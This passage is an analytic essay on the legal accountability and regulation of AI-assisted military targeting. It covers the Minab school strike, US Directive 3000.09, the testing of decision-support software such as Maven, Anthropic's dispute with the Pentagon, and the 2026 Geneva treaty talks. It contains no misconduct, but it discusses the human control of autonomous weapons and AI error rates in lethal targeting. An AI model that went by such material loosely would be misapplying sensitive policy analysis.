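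That makes Article 92 the easiest way to punish a careless approval. But a prosecutor has to show what the duty was. If no rule tells officers how to check a software recommendation, an officer can say that quick approval was normal practice. Punishment has been rare. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers after the Belgrade embassy bombing, and the Pentagon punished nobody after the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021.

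*State responsibility.* A country is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone. If it breaks the laws of war, it owes full reparation, which can include compensation, rehabilitation and an acknowledgment of what happened. This closes much of the responsibility gap, because victims don't need to show which programmer or officer was at fault.

When the United States makes a payment over a wrong strike, it usually doesn't admit that it broke the law. It settled with Iran in 1996 over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* distinguishes compensation that one state owes another from the victims' own right to reparation. The difference matters to families who don't trust their government to pass on the money.

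Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law if a state's forces took every feasible precaution, so even the state may not be liable. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if nobody acted with criminal intent. A state could go further and compensate every civilian its forces wrongly attack. It would then have a financial reason to reduce errors, and victims' families would not have to wait for lawyers to agree on who was careless.

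Companies that supply military software often know the most about its weaknesses, but American courts rarely make them pay for mistakes in war. Relatives of the *Vincennes* victims sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. American law also protects military contractors in many other cases if the government approved the design and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. An army that wants suppliers to answer for errors therefore needs contracts that hold them responsible, for example by requiring them to report error rates and bear the cost of faults they concealed.

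### Minab under the law

The legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum published a two-part analysis of the Minab strike in November 2026. Just Security's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether the strike violated humanitarian law, and Part II considers American accountability. Separating these questions makes the case easier to judge, because the evidence of a violation is much stronger than the evidence that any particular person committed a crime.

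Attackers have to verify their targets, and the Pentagon's legal manual, revised in 2023, also recognizes a duty to presume a building is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The school had a website and a painted playground, and the strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. On the reported facts, failing to notice any of this was probably a violation. More than 100 US-based experts in international law reached the same conclusion in April, according to Kumar. Human Rights Watch said the military's preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

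The United States has a possible defense in its manual, which says that poor military judgment, such as a mistake in an attack, does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions, and that forces may act in good faith on the information they have. This would help an officer whose recent, well-checked information turned out to be wrong, but it would help much less if nobody had compared an old record with pictures the military already had.

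Iran's conduct matters too. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reports questions about why Iran would put a school next to a military site. Defenders have a duty to keep civilians away from military targets where feasible. But breaking that duty would not have made the pupils lawful targets or excused the attackers from checking the target.

A violation of the laws of war is not always a war crime, as Rona explains in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). In September, however, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). One was the Minab attack, and the other hit a sports complex in the city of Lamerd on the same day. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022,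 and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. According to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that the Minab attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target.

"Reasonable grounds" is a far lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs. The mission had no replies from the United States and no full account of the American inquiry. It also wrote that "the United States" committed the crime, whereas a court would have to establish what a particular person knew. It is also debatable whether an attack is indiscriminate if the missiles precisely hit the building on the target list. The mission's position makes sense if choosing a target with almost no verification is much like not choosing a military target, but this needs a careful argument. Rona thinks the report could have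 made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical of the mission's reasoning, but treats it as beyond doubt that American forces committed war crimes in the conflict.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It adds that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the people involved did not at least consciously accept the risk.

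That goes further than the public evidence supports. A person who fails to look may not know something that would be obvious to anyone who did. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders knowingly bypassed alerts about old intelligence, those commanders may well have been reckless. Staff may have been only negligent if, as Bloomberg's sources say, they expected Maven to flag old data. Both accounts could be true of different people, and the approval log and saved screens could show who saw what.

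A senior commander may also have known about a risk that was small for each target but large for the whole list. Suppose the list includes 500 buildings that nobody has reviewed for seven years, and 2 percent of buildings change use each year. About 66 will have changed use. If a tenth of those are now civilian, each building on the list has only about a 1.3 percent chance of being a mistake, and an officer who handled one file might reasonably have thought the risk was low. The commander could not reasonably think so, because approving all 500 without a review should be expected to cause about seven wrong attacks.

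Kumar extends this argument to Defense Secretary Hegseth, who cut the staff responsible for reducing civilian harm and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. If the cuts removed checks that would have caught the error, they bear on who should answer politically. To convict anyone, however, a prosecutor would have to connect the cuts to this strike and show that the accused was aware of the risk, and the public evidence establishes neither.

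An international trial is unlikely, since neither the United States nor Iran had joined the International Criminal Court when the war began. Discipline under Article 92 is more realistic, if the inquiry finds that someone neglected a clear duty to review the target. The strongest claim is against the United States as a state, because it doesn't require proving that any individual was guilty or how much AI contributed. Palantir would probably escape liability even if Maven recommended the school as a target, because courts rarely hold contractors liable for combat deaths and the wrong label came from the military's own database.

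Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that this law is not suited to giving the public legal clarity immediately after an attack kills civilians. The legal judgment depends largely on what the attackers knew, and the evidence of that is usually in their own files. This is a good reason not to declare someone guilty within days, but it is also a reason to publish the files, since a military that keeps them secret can make the uncertainty last for years.

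### How much checking a commander owes

Commanders can't verify everything themselves, so they routinely rely on intelligence officers. Relying on software can be just as reasonable if the army has tested it on similar targets and the users know what it doesn't check. A high confidence score is not enough, because even if a score of 94 percent is accurate, about six of every 100 such recommendations will be wrong.

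The Cove's article describes a hypothetical commander who receives a recommendation with that score. An ally supplied the software, and people the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but published Australian doctrine does not set a standard for this case.

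The article suggests five questions for the legal officer. The most useful is whether the target can be identified as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. At Minab, a recent satellite picture would have provided that evidence. The article also proposes a second approval when the risk to civilians exceeds a set level or the recommendation came from an ally's software.

How much of this a commander owes should depend on the time available and how much harm a mistake would do. A rocket launcher about to fire on a town may justify acting within 90 seconds on a tested program's advice, but a building that has been on a list for years does not. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 planned targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That seems to have been feasible in the weeks before the war with Iran, at least for checking whether each building still looked military.

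A commander's duty to take care can also require using software. If a cheap program reliably detects schools that people miss, a commander who refuses to run it may be as careless as one who trusts a bad program. A commander who overrides its warning should have to record why.

In the Cove's scenario the strike goes well, but the author says the commander was lucky to have invented the right procedure on the spot. Another commander could follow a worse procedure and still hit the right target, and nobody would investigate. An army that examines only the strikes that kill civilians will punish unlucky commanders and learn little about the others. If it also reviews a random sample of the approvals that turned out well, it can find carelessness before it kills civilians.

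## Rules, tests and limits on use

An inquiry comes too late for the people a strike has killed. Other controls are supposed to act sooner. Lawyers review new weapons and engineers test them, military rules limit how commanders may use them, some suppliers restrict the use of their software, and states have tried to agree on a treaty. These controls leave different gaps:

| Control | Does it cover decision-support software? | Can anyone outside the command check it? | What follows a breach? |
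|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review and testing | Disputed | Rarely, because most results are secret | Often nothing, unless a strike goes wrong |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Congress can, to some extent | Discipline or loss of approval, if the Pentagon chooses |
| A supplier's conditions | Yes, if the contract says so | The supplier can, if it learns of the use | A lawsuit or the end of the contract |
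| The proposed treaty | No | States have not agreed on this | Nothing, because there is no treaty |

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, also requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

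A reviewer can't predict every strike, so a sensible reviewer would approve a searching drone only for certain places, targets and search times. Frequent software changes make review harder. If engineers retrain a drone's recognition program after lawyers approve it, the lawyers haven't reviewed the version in use.

Decision-support software may escape weapons review entirely, because it fires nothing and an army can class it as an intelligence tool. There is a good argument for reviewing it anyway, since a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day changes an army's method of fighting. But maps and radios also help armies attack, and nobody reviews them as weapons. Armies could reasonably follow Villar's distinction and review software that proposes particular targets, but not software that only displays information for people to interpret.

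### Testing more than the model

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that testing a language model by itself is a poor way to predict what will happen when a targeting staff uses it. AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the laws of war or military decision support. Companies mostly run their tests in calm, unchanging conditions. A military test would have to include the data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work.

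Suppose a program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 nominations when its records are up to date. Outdated records add another 50. A reviewer with enough time catches 80 percent of the mistakes, and a rushed one catches 20 percent:

| Conditions | Wrong nominations | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Current records, enough time | 20 | 4 |
| Outdated records, enough time | 70 | 14 |
| Outdated records, rushed reviewer | 70 | 56 |

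All three rows use the same model. A company could truthfully report that the model is 98 percent accurate, even though the number of wrong strikes varies by a factor of 14 across the rows.

Rare errors are also hard to test for. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a searching drone wrongly flags only about one harmless object in 20,000, as in the earlier example, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the results might not apply in a place where the tractors look different.

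Directive 3000.09 requires something close to what Shoker and Dorsey want, but only for weapons. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand the controls. After software changes, testers must check that safety features still work.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI much faster in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. One aim was to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That may be long enough to check a model's security and run standard tests, but it is very little time to find out how tired officers use the model with bad data.

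Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. Taken strictly, this might be too demanding, since nobody has proved that the human staffs the software would assist can do so. A fairer requirement would be to show that a staff makes fewer serious mistakes with the software than without it on the same exercise, which should include some outdated records and run at a wartime pace. An outside body would have to see the results, because the command that wants the software has a reason to interpret them favorably.

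### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about an earlier version. Much of the directive explains how to get approval for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

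According to a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that Just Security cites, the wording is vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. This makes some sense, but it is hard to show that anyone has broken a standard that can adapt to almost any situation.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Its design must take account of the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. Developers must minimize failures, but the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and gives no number.

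The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Its policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman must then approve it before troops can use it. They check the legal review, test results, training and controls. A major change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

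Weapons that may attack only what an operator has selected are exempt from senior review. So are weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they aim at objects and an operator supervises them. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another covers weapons such as jammers, which use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

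The exemption for defending ships fits the Phalanx gun well, but it depends on supervision that may rarely work in practice. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, and an operator who has five seconds may not be able to do that. The restriction to targeting objects also protects people less than it seems to, because the Pentagon counts aircraft and ships as military equipment even when they have crews.

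For other weapons, the directive is stricter than its critics sometimes suggest. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model needs senior review, because the directive doesn't count a type of tank as a "specific target group". A drone with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs senior review, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by promising that operators will use only the semi-autonomous mode. The exemption for defensive weapons doesn't cover an uncrewed vessel that keeps firing after losing contact, because nobody is supervising it.

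However, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and may be more tempted to do so as the number of weapons grows. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, compared with $225 million when it set up the group in late 2025. If the money produces dozens of new weapons with frequent software changes, the senior officials who review them could become as rushed as the officers who approve individual targets.

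### Software the directive leaves out

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so Maven can recommend 1,000 targets a day without going through the directive's senior review. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons should also count as a weapon. This would close an important gap, because a network can choose a target and send an ordinary drone to hit it, and the drone alone might look like a simple weapon that flies where someone sends it.

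But the definition CSIS proposes still covers only software that can select and attack "without further intervention by a human operator". Software that needs an officer to click before each strike would fall outside it, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each target. Just Security raises a related problem with what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It is unclear where such agents fit among the Pentagon's categories.

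The simplest solution would be a separate review for software that nominates targets, with tests of its whole working environment. Classifying the software as a weapon could subject it to rules that make little sense for a database, such as a requirement to show how it can be made to stop firing.

The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

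### Who can check the Pentagon, and the revision due in 2026

The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons since the defense act for 2025, so some lawmakers should see more than the public does. The military can punish an officer who uses a weapon outside its approval, but a civilian injured by that weapon can't sue under the directive.

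On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Regular reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but each one could loosen the rules. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego (2026)).

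A public text would at least let Congress compare the old requirements with the new ones. But the presidential memorandum also has a classified annex, and Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) raises the concern that the most important answers about autonomous weapons will be in it.

### How Britain and China draw the line

Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. In practice, this is close to the American standard and does not require a person to approve every strike. The defense ministry's 2024 rules for military AI cover AI systems in general, not just weapons, so they are more likely to apply to decision-support systems,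 but outsiders rely on the ministry to report how well the rules work.

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, involve no human at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways people don't expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, hardly any army would want what it prohibits, and adding an off switch would be enough to escape it. China could therefore support the ban without giving up a useful weapon. The paper states a diplomatic position and does not bind Chinese commanders.

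### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons. He did not oppose them in all circumstances and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January memorandum had ordered officials to put that condition into AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit an autonomous weapon as long as its use complied with the laws of war.

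After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

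Neither ruling decides whether it would be wise to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. The government has also been inconsistent. Modern Diplomacy reports that the June memorandum includes a waiver for Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced model, which the National Security Agency was using.

### Whether a company should set the limits

A company often knows more than its customers about where its product fails. If a manufacturer has tested a tire only up to 100 miles an hour, it can reasonably refuse to sell the tire for a faster car. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about reliability. A company's employees may also object morally to a use of their work, and a government can usually buy from someone else.

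The strongest objection to letting companies limit military use of their AI is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A company might also change its limits during a war. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, partly to guard against "CEO-level decisions".

Much of this objection concerns a supplier's power to switch a system off. That power is more dangerous than a limit both sides agreed to in advance, because a commander can plan around a contract that rules out autonomous weapons but not around a model that stops working during an attack. The June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling or changing an AI system in government use without federal approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal. The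 first rule seems reasonable for software that troops depend on, but the second could discourage suppliers from asking for even good limits.

Lawmakers have more reason to set limits if companies set none. A law could apply to every supplier, whereas a company that sets its own limits may simply lose the contract to a competitor with fewer scruples or a worse product.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would also have prevented little of the harm seen so far. Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran, where people formally approved the targets. If Claude had summarized the file on the Minab school and an officer had then approved the strike, the limit would not have applied. Villar argues that such a limit can make human approval look like a sufficient safeguard when it isn't. Shoker and Dorsey think companies' "red lines" set a very low bar and distract from the decision-support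 tools those companies already supply.

The condition would still keep Claude out of a drone that searches for people while out of contact with any operator, and it keeps at least one person in a position to refuse a strike. A supplier that wanted to reduce wrong strikes could also require the military to check each target against evidence the model didn't use, and to report the model's serious errors. These terms would be difficult to enforce on classified networks, where the supplier may never learn what its model did.

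### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Most supporters of new rules want states to ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and regulate the others, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

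A group of government experts worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft of the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft would ban weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require realistic tests and set out detailed measures for human judgment and control.

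The ICRC wanted two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of them. The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude objects such as buses, which can be lawful targets while carrying soldiers but be full of commuters an hour later.

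Applied to weapons and attacks like those in Ukraine, Iran and at sea, these proposals would have the following effects:

| Weapon and target | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Allowed, under human control |
| A drone that searches an empty field for tanks for five minutes | Probably allowed |
| A drone that searches trenches for soldiers | Banned |
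| A drone programmed to find propane tanks at a gas station | Banned |
| Software that recommends bombing a school, with an officer's approval | Not covered |

The ban on targeting people is the hardest rule for an army under attack to accept. If infantry are about to overrun a position and jamming has cut every link, its defenders may have no better weapon than a drone that attacks anyone in front of them. An exception for such emergencies would be hard to police, because an army could claim an emergency along much of a front line. The main argument for a full ban is that a drone's software has difficulty recognizing surrender.

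The rule about objects is easier to defend. It would exclude some lawful targets, such as civilian trucks carrying ammunition, but soldiers could still attack these with weapons a person aims. The last row of the table shows the largest gap. The diplomats' working definition, which Villar quotes, covers only weapons that act without an operator's intervention. Most decision-support software therefore falls outside the talks because a human gives approval, however briefly.

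### The review conference in Geneva

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the adopted version heavily watered down. The convention's member countries then met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

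Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A large majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision.

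Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates saw a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

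The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are undecided. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States could block that too. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries.

Existing humanitarian law already applies to AI targeting, and Russia and the United States have long argued that it is sufficient. It forbids an army to send a drone against a gas station full of civilians, and a new treaty would not stop an army willing to break the old rules. But existing law does not specify how long a drone may search without contact with its operator or whether it may hunt for people. Clear rules on both would help armies that want to comply and make violations easier to prove.

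The other main objection is military. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American leaders have said the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A country that gives up these weapons also has no easy way to check that others have done so. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code that a soldier can change after the inspection.

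The ICRC (2026) points to blinding lasers, which states banned under the same convention before their use became widespread. That success is a limited precedent because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much military capability, whereas Ukraine and Russia already rely on software to get drones past jammers. Limits on targeting people may be more realistic than a ban on weapons that select tanks.

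Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, or through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Either route could produce stricter rules much sooner, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. A treaty without them could still bind many countries that buy or build drones, and might make companies in those countries less willing to supply such weapons to anyone. But it would do little for people in Ukraine while Russia stayed out.
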